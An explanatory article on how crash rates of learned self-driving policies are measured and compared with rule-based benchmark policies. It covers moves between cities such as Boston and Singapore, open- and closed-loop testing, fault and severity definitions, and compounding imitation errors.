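# Crash rates of learned driving policies under distribution shift, measured against a benchmark policy

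## Driving policies, crashes and unfamiliar conditions

An automated vehicle's driving policy turns what the vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a path to follow. Engineers used to write driving policies by hand, but many newer ones are learned from recorded driving or in simulation. A learned policy can drive well on roads like those in its training data and badly on others, so researchers also test it in conditions that differ from its training and count its crashes. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by a stated amount of driving, such as test runs, kilometres or miles.

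A learned driving policy's crash rate needs a point of comparison. One option is a benchmark policy, which is a fixed driving policy, usually a set of written rules, that researchers run through the same tests. If the learned policy crashes more or less often than the benchmark in unfamiliar conditions, it is not obvious what to conclude, because the crash rates depend on how well the learned policy drives, how hard the test is and how good the benchmark is.

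A driving policy trained only on Boston traffic faces unfamiliar conditions in Singapore. Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, and the cities also differ in road layout and amount of traffic. Researchers favor this pair because both cities appear in nuPlan, a public dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

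### What a policy takes in and puts out

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving policy's move from Boston to Singapore in simulation. The policy receives its vehicle's speed and goal, along with information about nearby vehicles, road edges and lanes. Ten times a second, it outputs a small change in position and heading. The simulator provides the information about the surroundings directly, so the policy cannot make errors by misreading camera images.

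Other policies start from raw sensor data. UniAD, a learned model of this kind, produces six waypoints half a second apart, and a separate controller then steers the vehicle along them, as Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, explains. When such a vehicle hits a parked car, the mistake may lie in the perception or in the planning. (Many papers call the driving policy a "planner", which can mean the whole system or only its last stage.)

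### How engineers make a policy

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Wang and colleagues trained their Boston policy this way on 3,200 short scenarios. The method is convenient because it doesn't require a written definition of good driving, but this is also its weakness. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, points out that imitation includes no explicit notion of avoiding a collision. Small errors can also compound once the vehicle enters situations unlike those in the recordings.

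Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy drives in a simulator, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Wang and colleagues used a reward of plus 1 for reaching the goal and minus 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. But a policy can earn a high reward and still drive oddly. When the same team trained a policy on reward alone, it reached its goals almost every time but moved less like a human driver. *Imitation Is Not Enough* combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving with a simple reward, which cut failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone.

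The oldest method is to write rules. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy with seven rules, in order of importance: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near the planned route, and stay aligned with it. The policy generates candidate paths, scores each against the rules and picks the best. If no path satisfies every rule, it breaks the less important ones. A simpler design in nuPlan follows the centre of the lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula based on the gap to the car ahead.

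A rule-based policy's rules contain assumptions, even though the policy isn't trained on data from a particular city as a learned one is. The seven-rule policy assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity. In one case that Patrikar and colleagues examined, a car was approaching from behind, and the policy planned to move off too slowly to avoid a rear-end collision.

### Tests that let the vehicle move and tests that do not

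An open-loop test scores the policy's planned paths against a recording of a human driver, without carrying them out. If the Boston policy plans to drift half a metre to the left, the drift counts as an error, but the next plan still starts from the human driver's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the vehicle, so the drift remains and changes the situation the policy has to handle next.

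Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same policies in opposite order. On nuPlan's scores, which run from 0 to 1, Karnchanachari and colleagues measured 0.90 in open loop for a learned imitation policy and 0.30 for the IDM policy. In closed loop, with traffic that responds, the learned policy scored 0.67 and the IDM policy 0.76. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra training on dangerous situations cut the closed-loop collision rate of another learned model, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%, even though its planned paths ended up further from the recorded ones. An open-loop collision rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a policy would crash while driving.

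The term "closed loop" does not specify how other road users behave. With replayed traffic, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replayed traffic because it is realistic and repeatable, but this means no other car will brake for the tested vehicle. If the policy slows down earlier than the original human driver did, the recorded car behind may hit it, and the test counts a crash that a real driver would probably have prevented.

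Reactive traffic responds to the tested vehicle. In nuPlan, the reactive cars follow the IDM formula, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that making the cars reactive reduces false collisions. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises IDM cars as rigid and replaces them with learned ones. Wang and colleagues let copies of the tested policy drive every moving vehicle, so a crash in their simulated Singapore can involve two cars running the same Boston-trained policy.

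### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is tested or used. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, define it in terms of what the policy observes. They note that it does damage partly because a network can learn to rely on features that only happened to accompany good driving in the training data. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' policies, trained in Singapore, kept to the left side of the road in simulated Boston, and one vehicle hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds.

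Training conditions are test situations that were not used in training but have the same kinds of places, traffic and objects as the training data. For the Boston policy, these are Boston recordings that the researchers set aside. Shifted conditions are test situations that differ from the training data in a stated way. Here, they are the recordings from Singapore.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test areas barely overlap, then used the same scenes, which no model had trained on, to compare models trained on the old and new splits. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when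 trained on the new split. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. So some of the good driving seen in training conditions comes from memory of particular streets.

A new city changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the crash rate. *Fail2Drive* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location, so that the alteration is the only difference. A junction in Boston has no such match in Singapore, and results also vary between districts of Singapore. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a version of SparseDrive trained only on Boston data had an open-loop collision rate of 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village.

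Shift can also do most of its harm without causing crashes. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy failed to reach its goal in 57.7% of its Singapore runs, but collisions played a part in only 3.9%. It left the road in 36.0% of runs and ran out of time in another 20.5%. Further training by trial and error on maps of Singapore reduced failures to 7.7% and collisions to 0.7%, but the policy was then no longer driving in an unfamiliar city.

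### Why a crash rate alone is hard to read

Suppose the Boston policy crashes in 6% of its runs in Singapore. The policy may be poor, or it may have done reasonably well on very hard tests, some of which may be impossible to pass. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) tested a rule-based policy on ordinary scenarios, using hindsight to pick the best settings for each one. The policy still collided in 3.2% of them. That is the lowest rate this policy could reach, but it could not change lanes, and a better driver might collide less often. Even so, it would be odd to judge a 6% crash rate on those scenarios as if zero were known to be achievable.

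Running a benchmark policy on the same tests gives a sense of how hard they are. Patrikar and colleagues did this for shifts from Boston to Singapore and from Singapore to Boston. Their test is open-loop, so a collision means that a three-second plan ran into the recorded path of another road user.

| Policy | Collision rate, Boston | Collision rate, Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained in Boston | 0.76% | 0.59% |
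| Learned, trained in Singapore | 1.05% | 0.39% |
| Rule-based | 1.12% | 0.36% |

The Boston policy (top row) collides less often in Singapore than in Boston, but it goes from beating the rule-based benchmark to losing to it. The benchmark's collision rate fell by two thirds between the two cities because the Singapore scenes are much emptier, with an average of 3.23 neighbouring vehicles against 11.26 in Boston. The Boston policy's lower rate in Singapore therefore doesn't show that it handles the new city well.

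In the other direction, the collision rate of the policy trained in Singapore nearly triples in Boston. The benchmark's rate also triples, and the learned policy goes from slightly worse than the benchmark in Singapore to slightly better in Boston. The change of city still seems to have done harm, because on the same Boston scenes the policy trained in Boston collides in 0.76% of cases and the one trained in Singapore in 1.05% (middle and top rows). The comparison with the benchmark doesn't show this harm, probably because the benchmark assumes constant velocity, which works worst in dense traffic. A benchmark policy partly accounts for differences in test difficulty, but its own weaknesses also affect the comparison.

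*CORAL* (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in one simulated town and tested it in eight, including the training town. Its collision rate ranged from 1% to 25% across the towns, where all the obstacles were static. The comparison policies drove only in the training town, so the other seven have no benchmark, and we can't tell how much of the spread comes from the policy and how much from the towns.

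A benchmark can also help locate a fault within a vehicle. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planning stage with hand-written alternatives. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 of those runs using the same, sometimes faulty, perception, so better planning would have prevented those 31 crashes. The comparison can't show whether the other 151 came from bad perception, planning errors common to both planners, or tests that no driver could pass.

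### Three references that people confuse

The word "benchmark" has three different meanings in this field. A rule-based benchmark policy does all of the driving, and its crash rate mainly provides a reference level for a particular set of tests. The policy doesn't have to drive like a person or even drive well.

A reference driver model simulates an attentive human driver whose crash avoidance sets a minimum standard for automated vehicles. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two such models. In one, when a car cutting in strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, the simulated driver takes 1.15 seconds to perceive and react, then brakes hard if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the regulation's guidance treats the crash as preventable, and the automated vehicle should avoid it too. Waymo's version,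 in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), bases its response times on people who had their eyes on the road, and the company can make the test stricter by choosing a faster response.

These models can misrepresent how people drive. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two UN models on 38 real near-crashes, in all of which the human drivers had avoided a crash. The model described above crashed in three of them, while the other generally braked much earlier than the humans had. Olleja and colleagues call the models "human benchmarks", a term that could be confused with the third reference.

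A human benchmark, in the stricter sense, is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted to match the automated vehicle's roads, area and definition of a crash. Waymo publishes these benchmarks for the cities where it operates. For crashes with a reported injury, the benchmark is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so even for human drivers, location alone can more than triple the crash rate.

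In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, which requires vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). If a policy trained in Boston outperforms a rule-based policy in simulated Singapore, that does not show that it meets this requirement, because nobody has shown that the rule-based policy drives as well as a competent human.

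## How crashes are counted

A crash rate is a number of crashes divided by an amount of driving, and researchers define both in different ways. The same test runs can therefore give several crash rates, and the choice of definitions sometimes changes which of two policies looks safer.

### Which contacts count as crashes

The broadest crash rate counts every contact between the tested vehicle and anything else, whoever caused it. An at-fault crash rate counts only the contacts that a stated rule attributes to the tested vehicle. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both rates for eight learned policies in *Senna-2*. They built three-dimensional simulations from clips of risky real driving, each 15 to 40 seconds long, and measured how often each policy collided in 256 of them.

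| Policy | Clips with any collision | Clips with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| GenAD | 55.7% | 24.4% |
| TransFuser | 43.5% | 26.9% |
| Senna | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| RAD | 28.1% | 11.3% |
| Senna-2 | 26.9% | 7.7% |

TransFuser has far fewer collisions than GenAD but slightly more at-fault ones. The order of RAD and Senna also reverses between total and at-fault collisions, but their at-fault rates differ by less than one clip in 256, so they are effectively tied on that measure.

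The definition of a crash also affects how large an improvement appears. From Senna to Senna-2, the rate of all collisions fell by 13% and the rate of at-fault collisions fell by 31%. The two falls are similar in percentage points (4.1 and 3.4), but the at-fault rate was much lower to begin with.

Song and colleagues count a collision as at-fault if it results from the tested vehicle's "inappropriate decisions". That wording leaves a lot to judgement, so another team could classify the same collisions differently and get a different at-fault rate.

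In nuPlan, fault for a crash depends on positions and movements. As Karnchanachari and colleagues describe it, the tested vehicle is at fault if it hits something that has stopped, hits something in front of it, or collides with a vehicle in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or if it was standing still.

Treating rear-end collisions as not the tested vehicle's fault works well with replayed traffic, which can't brake for that vehicle. But under this rule, a policy also isn't blamed when it brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end crash. Some crashes fit two of the rule's categories. In one example from Song and colleagues, a vehicle hits the one driven by the older Senna model from behind during a lane change. That could count as a lane-change collision, which is the tested vehicle's fault, or as a rear-end collision, which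 isn't.

Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics* module, a tool for scoring simulated driving, labels a collision as front, side or rear according to which edge of the tested vehicle overlaps most with the other vehicle. These labels show what kinds of crashes make up the total, but not who was to blame. In a front collision, for example, the other car may have cut in.

It makes sense to publish the any-contact rate next to the at-fault rate. The at-fault rate is closer to what most people mean by a driving mistake, while the any-contact rate is a check on the fault rule. If other vehicles keep running into a policy that is never officially to blame, it may be driving in a way that others can't anticipate. (Crash statistics for human drivers use other definitions again, such as police-reported crashes and crashes with an injury.)

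### How severe the crashes are

A plain count gives a scrape at walking pace the same weight as a crash at full speed. nuPlan makes a rough distinction by what the vehicle hit, regardless of impact speed. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the score for that scenario to zero, while one collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves it.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, measured collision speeds for two versions of a learned policy called DrivoR. One version learned by imitating human drivers. The other learned through self-play, practising in a simulator where copies of the same policy drove the other vehicles. Both were tested in HUGSIM, a closed-loop test that reconstructs real streets in 3D. The imitation version collided at an average of 5.27 metres per second (19 km/h) and the self-play version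 at 1.95 metres per second (7 km/h). Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same car would have about seven times as much energy at the higher average.

HUGSIM's overall score doesn't reflect this difference. In its most difficult tier, where other vehicles behave most aggressively, the imitation version scored 32.5 and the self-play version 21.6. Rowe and colleagues looked at the runs and found that the imitation version tended to drive fast, which let it outrun cars that were on course to hit it, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. They conclude that the imitation version scored higher because it drove less safely. This is plausible, although the average speeds cover all four tiers, not just the most difficult one.

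An average collision speed also has limits of its own. It contains no information about how often a policy crashes, and the tested vehicle's speed can understate the impact if the other car is moving fast. One way to combine frequency and severity is to give each crash a weight *w* and divide the total by the amount of driving:

severity-weighted crash rate = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / amount of driving

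A weighted crash rate equals the ordinary crash rate if every collision has a weight of 1. Otherwise, the result depends heavily on the weights. Rowe and colleagues' training reward includes a collision penalty with a base of up to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. With the full base, the penalty for a collision at 5.27 metres per second is only 10% larger than for one at 1.95. With no base it is 2.7 times as large, and with weights proportional to kinetic energy it would be 7.3 times as large. Since the choice of weights is a matter of judgement, a plain count together with the impact speeds is easier to interpret than a single weighted figure.

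### Runs, kilometres and hours

The amount of driving can also change a comparison. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLRE, a correction stage for existing learned policies that requires no retraining. CLRE adjusts the policy's planned path to keep the vehicle moving and away from other road users, then rejects any path that would come too close to their predicted positions. A radar can also trigger extra braking. Hu and colleagues tested CLRE with a policy called VAD on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test.

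| | VAD alone | VAD with CLRE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 117 | 97 | −17% |
| Collisions per route | 0.53 | 0.44 | −17% |
| Distance driven (collisions divided by collisions per km) | 14.3 km | 17.3 km | +21% |
| Collisions per km | 8.19 | 5.62 | −31% |
| Average share of route completed | 55.7% | 71.5% | +15.8 points |

Adding CLRE to VAD reduced collisions by 17% per route and by 31% per kilometre. The figures differ because the vehicle drove further with CLRE. On one route, VAD alone planned a path of zero length and stayed at the start until time ran out, while the version with CLRE completed the route. A vehicle that never leaves the start is unlikely to crash, so counting collisions per route puts a policy that drives further at a disadvantage.

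Dividing by kilometres corrects for differences in distance driven only if every kilometre is equally dangerous. This isn't true on Bench2Drive, where the routes contain staged hazards such as another vehicle cutting in. The average run was also very short, at 65 metres for VAD alone and 78 metres with CLRE. The rate of 5.62 collisions per kilometre therefore depends largely on how closely the designers spaced the hazards, and it can't be compared with a rate from ordinary roads.

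Crash rates per hour are worse than rates per kilometre for comparing policies that drive at different speeds, because the hourly rate equals the rate per kilometre multiplied by the average speed in kilometres per hour. If two policies have the same rate per kilometre and one drives half as fast, its hourly rate is half as high. Time spent waiting also lowers the hourly rate. On a subset of 36 routes, VAD with CLRE averaged 2.43 metres per second (8.7 km/h) and had 3.18 collisions per kilometre, or about 28 per hour.

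### When a run ends at its first crash

Hu and colleagues also tested UniAD on 11 routes and counted 17 collisions, so their runs must continue after a crash. Other tests end the run at the first crash or count at most one crash per run. Song and colleagues, for example, count a clip with three collisions the same as a clip with one.

Counting at most one crash per run makes policies that crash often look more alike. Suppose policy A averages 0.5 crashes per full run, policy B averages 1, and crashes happen at random moments. If runs continue after a crash, B's crash rate is twice A's. If each run ends at its first crash, the share of runs with a crash is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of crashes in a full run. That share is 39% for A and 63% for B, only 1.6 times as high.

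The rate per kilometre is less sensitive to this choice. Ending a run early removes both the later crashes and the later kilometres, so the expected rate doesn't change if the risk is the same all along the route. It can change if the hazards are unevenly spread, because a policy that crashes at an easy junction may never reach the difficult one further on.

If a run continues after a crash, one mistake can lead to several contacts, and the vehicle may end up in a position that no sensible driver would be in. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the older Senna model hit a merging car and then output an unreasonable decision to turn right. For a similar reason, they discarded everything after the first collision when they trained Senna-2 in simulation. The share of runs with at least one crash is usually the easiest figure to interpret. If researchers also publish a total count, they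 should explain when a second contact counts as a new crash.

### Crashing less by driving less

A policy can lower its crash rate by barely driving. Hu and colleagues showed this incidentally on the 36-route subset, when they removed parts of CLRE to see what each one did. One part, the progress term, favours paths that lead further along the route. Another, the feasibility test, rejects paths too close to other road users.

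| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Route completion | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLRE | 10 | 3.18 | 75.2% | 22 |
| Without progress term | 2 | 0.79 | 57.6% | 15 |
| Without feasibility test | 17 | 5.40 | 74.4% | 20 |

Without the progress term, collisions fell from 10 to 2. By crash rate alone, this version is by far the safest, but it completed seven fewer routes. Dividing by distance doesn't correct for the missed routes, because the rate per kilometre also fell by 75%. The vehicle drove only about 20% less, but the distance it missed may have contained most of the danger. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that a stalled vehicle may never reach the place where the conflict happens.

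The average speed also fell from 2.43 to 1.64 metres per second, which may have prevented some collisions. The totals can't separate the two explanations. Comparing only the routes where both versions reached the staged hazard would help, although those routes might be easier.

The version without the feasibility test is easier to interpret because it drove within 0.2% of the distance full CLRE did, so extra driving can't explain its extra collisions. Confidence intervals are still needed to judge whether the difference between 10 and 17 collisions could be chance.

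Hu and colleagues also applied CLRE to a policy called DriveTransformer on 11 routes. Collisions fell from 20 to 5, but route completion fell from 85.4% to 71.1%, and only one route counted as a success with or without CLRE. Collisions fell proportionally much more than distance driven, so the vehicle may well have driven more carefully.

A crash rate should always be reported with route completion, the average share of the intended route that the vehicle covered, measured on the same runs. This applies to both the benchmark policy and the learned one. Total distance is less informative because it may fall only modestly even when many routes go unfinished. For tests with a staged hazard, the number of runs that reached the hazard would be even better. When Wang and colleagues' Boston policy drove in Singapore, an unfamiliar city, most of its failures involved no collision, so a crash rate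 alone would not count them.

### What composite scores hide

Many tests combine crashes and progress into one driving score. In nuPlan's closed-loop test, each scenario's score is a weighted average of four measures, multiplied by several factors that can reduce it to zero. The measures are keeping enough time to avoid a collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The factors cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving into oncoming traffic and making too little progress.

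Policies that drive very differently can get the same score of this kind. A policy that covers half the human driver's distance in every scenario and is otherwise perfect scores 13.5/16, or 0.84. A policy that drives perfectly in 84% of scenarios and hits another vehicle in the other 16% also scores 0.84. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving.

The averaging can reverse a ranking. In the reactive-traffic test of the first public nuPlan challenge, team AID matched or beat team Pegasus on all eight measures, including avoiding at-fault collisions (0.969 to 0.946). Pegasus still received the higher overall score, 0.851 to 0.838, probably because a scenario's score can fall to zero only once. If Pegasus failed several measures in the same few scenarios while AID's failures were spread across more scenarios, AID would lose more points overall.

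Bench2Drive's driving score was more helpful in Hu and colleagues' experiment. When they removed the progress term, the policy barely drove, and its score fell from 63.6 to 53.1. However, those two scores alone don't show that collisions also fell by 80%. Composite scores are useful for ranking competition entries, but they can't replace the crash rate and route completion.

### Why open-loop collision figures mislead

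An open-loop "collision" is only an overlap between a planned path and a recorded one. On a real drive, the vehicle would probably have replanned before reaching the overlap. Open-loop tests can also miss crashes, because small drifts that would lead to a crash on a real drive never build up.

NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test built from photorealistic reconstructions of real recordings. It puts the tested vehicle on a collision course with a car that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. Because every run contains such a threat, collision rates of 30% or 60% are common and don't represent everyday driving.

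*CriticalScenes* applied its extra training to both UniAD and SparseDrive. It tested each policy in open loop on 20 new dangerous scenes, checking plans three seconds ahead, and then in closed loop on 2,000 NeuroNCAP runs.

| Policy | Open-loop collisions, before and after | NeuroNCAP collisions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 9.64% → 3.63% | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 10.82% → 7.69% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

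The training improved UniAD's open-loop results far more than SparseDrive's. In closed loop, UniAD hardly improved, while SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. UniAD hit stationary cars in 23.1% of runs, down from 33.1%, but it collided slightly more often with oncoming cars and with cars coming from the side.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper disagreement in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They trained copies of the DiffusionDrive policy on four sets of 50 artificial scenes. For one set, they built a simplified stand-in for DiffusionDrive that uses the positions of road users instead of camera images. This reduced the computation needed to search for manoeuvres by another car that would make DiffusionDrive crash. They paired each manoeuvre with a safe escape path. The open-loop test was Challenger,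 in which another car passes close to the tested vehicle.

| Extra training scenes | Open-loop collisions (Challenger) | Closed-loop collisions (NeuroNCAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Near misses, no evasive action | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Scripted threats | 0.78% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from artificial deviations | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Threats aimed at DiffusionDrive | 1.02% | 19.2% |

Of the four sets, the one with the best open-loop result had the worst closed-loop result, and vice versa. The policy learned from the near-miss scenes to copy a recorded driver who passes the other car without reacting. Not reacting works well on Challenger because it contains only scenes in which the recorded path is safe, but it does not work well on NeuroNCAP, where the other car is on a collision course.

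The open-loop and closed-loop tests also use different scenes and image-generation methods, so neither comparison isolates the effect of closing the loop. Even so, in both studies the open-loop results were misleading about which policy or training set improved most.

Crash rates also depend on how researchers average their results. In ordinary open-loop driving, Seyam and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.094% for SparseDrive using the usual method, which averages over the moments within each plan. When they count a plan as a collision if it overlaps another road user at any moment, the rate is 1.60%, or 17 times as high. DiffusionDrive's closed-loop rate on NeuroNCAP is 29.0% if every run counts equally and 37.5% if the three types of threat count equally.

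Crash rates for the same policy on the same test can differ for unknown reasons. For SparseDrive without extra training, Seyam and colleagues measured a NeuroNCAP collision rate of 28.0%, while *CriticalScenes* reports 52.7%. Both figures give the three types of threat equal weight, so the averaging doesn't explain the gap. Much of it seems to come from stationary cars, which SparseDrive hit in 56.3% of the *CriticalScenes* runs but almost always avoided in Seyam and colleagues' tests. The improved SparseDrive in *CriticalScenes* has a collision rate of 28.2%, about the same as the unimproved one in the other study. Crash rates from the same named test can therefore be compared only if the policies ran in the same set-up.

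## How crash rates change in unfamiliar conditions

A learned policy can encounter unfamiliar conditions even on the streets where it trained, because its own mistakes can lead to situations missing from its training data. Researchers also create shifts deliberately by changing the roads, traffic or obstacles. Both kinds of shift can combine in a closed-loop test.

### Shifts that a policy causes itself

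Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of competent driving, which rarely show a car half out of its lane or about to hit something. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car ends up in a situation a little unlike the recordings, where the policy's next decision is less reliable and can take the car further off course. Researchers call this compounding errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose that a run consists of *T* decisions and that the policy departs from the expert it imitates in a fraction *ε* of them, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Each step of the run costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. The policy's expected total cost is then at most

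expert's expected cost + *T*²*ε*

The bound grows with the square of the run length, *T*, because a longer run gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more time for that mistake to have effects. The probability of a mistake is at most *Tε*, and its effects last at most *T* steps. In the worst case, the policy makes its first mistake at the start and never recovers.

As an example, take a policy that makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert in one of every 10,000.

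| Length of run | Decisions (*T*) | Extra cost if each mistake affects one step (*Tε*) | Upper limit on extra cost (*T*²*ε*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 600 | 0.06 | 36 |

Doubling the run from 10 to 20 seconds quadruples the limit on the average number of bad steps. For a one-minute run, the limit is 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving.

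The bound holds only if *ε* describes new driving in the same conditions as the expert's, so it doesn't cover a move to another city. It also counts every departure from the expert as a full mistake, which is too strict for steering, where many slightly different angles are fine. The bound is an upper limit, and a policy that can return to its lane after a mistake will do much better.

The bound grows with the square of the run's length, but it applies to the total number of bad steps, not to the crash rate. If the expert never crashes, the policy can't crash before it first departs from the expert, so the share of runs with a crash is at most *Tε*, or 6% for the one-minute run.

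Some imitation policies closely match human choices on recordings but do much worse when they drive for themselves. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy on 30 hours of human driving. On new recordings, 94.9% of its choices were close to the human driver's. When it drove for itself in scenes taken from nine-second recordings, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 66.6% of runs. Either compounding errors or single bad decisions at critical moments would produce a gap like this.

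SimLingo is a learned policy that drives from one front-facing camera. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues found in *RoG-DAgger* (2026) that collisions account for about 80% of its failed routes on Bench2Drive. They also measured time-to-collision, the number of seconds left before contact if nothing changes. By that measure, near-collisions were far more common in SimLingo's test drives than in its training data, probably because the data came from a rule-based expert that seldom gets into dangerous situations.

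One remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The learned policy drives, an expert demonstrates what to do in the situations it reaches, and the policy trains again with those demonstrations added to its data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed that the extra loss can then grow in proportion to the run's length instead of its square, provided the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited further loss.

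Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 samples in this way, and SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 73.5%. They also replaced its language model, which they report made little difference. Without the samples from the moments before the expert took over, the success rate was only 68.0%, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning to avoid trouble. Expert demonstrations don't always help with that, because in about 30% of the situations leading up to a collision, the plan of a commonly used expert would still have ended in a crash.

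### New places

In 2020, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, an early test of driving on unfamiliar roads. It runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policies learned by imitating a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then drove on types of road that the town lacks, including roundabouts, hills and turns that aren't right angles. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination without an infraction, such as a crash or a traffic violation.

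| Learned policy | Success, unusual turns | Success, hills | Success, roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Its teacher, which sees the simulator's true state | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Robust Imitative Planning | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model both scored almost 100% on an older CARLA test that also took place in a new town. The new town did little harm there, so the unfamiliar road shapes are the more likely cause of the failures in CARNOVEL. Perception errors can't fully explain the failures either, because the teacher policy was given the exact position of everything around it and still failed nearly every run.

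Robust Imitative Planning, the method that Filos and colleagues proposed, trains several networks on the same kind of data. Each network *k* estimates the probability *q*ₖ(*y*) that an expert would drive a given path *y*. The version in the table picks the path whose lowest estimate is highest:

chosen path = the *y* that maximises minₖ log *q*ₖ(*y*)

The rule avoids any path that even one network rates as very unlikely for an expert. On familiar roads the networks' ratings are mostly similar, so the rule changes little. On a roundabout the ratings may differ, and the rule can then change which path is chosen. Driving with the rule still failed in more than half of the roundabout runs.

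These success rates can't be converted into crash rates. On the unusual turns, Learning by Cheating completed no runs, yet it had about a quarter fewer infractions per kilometre than another version of Robust Imitative Planning that completed 84%. The margins of error are wide, but the two measures don't rank policies the same way.

When Patrikar and colleagues swapped Boston and Singapore, the difference in traffic density made the collision rates hard to interpret. Two other measures are less sensitive to traffic and show the effect of the move more clearly: whether a three-second plan left the drivable area ("off-road"), and the average distance between the plan and the human driver's path ("error").

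| Policy | Off-road, Boston | Off-road, Singapore | Error, Boston | Error, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained in Boston | 0.10% | 0.45% | 0.41 m | 0.76 m |
| Learned, trained in Singapore | 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.57 m | 0.44 m |
| Rule-based | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.04 m | 1.08 m |

The policy trained in Boston went off the road 4.5 times as often in Singapore as in Boston, even though it collided less often. The policy trained in Singapore went off the road about as often in Boston as in Singapore. The rule-based policy's plans differed most from a human's, but the difference was about the same in both cities.

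Patrikar and colleagues used this contrast to build RuleFuser, which combines the two kinds of policy. Both score the same candidate paths. The rule-based policy first divides a fixed number of points among the paths. A network then adds points to each path according to how well the training data supports it, and RuleFuser chooses the path with the most points. In an unfamiliar scene the network adds few points, so the rules have more influence.

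When the network was trained in Boston, RuleFuser's collision rate in Singapore was 0.34%, compared with 0.59% for the learned policy and 0.36% for the rules alone. When the network was trained in Singapore, RuleFuser's collision rate in Boston was 0.90%, compared with 1.05% for the learned policy and 1.12% for the rules alone. The second result is more impressive, because in Singapore the combination was barely better than the rules alone.

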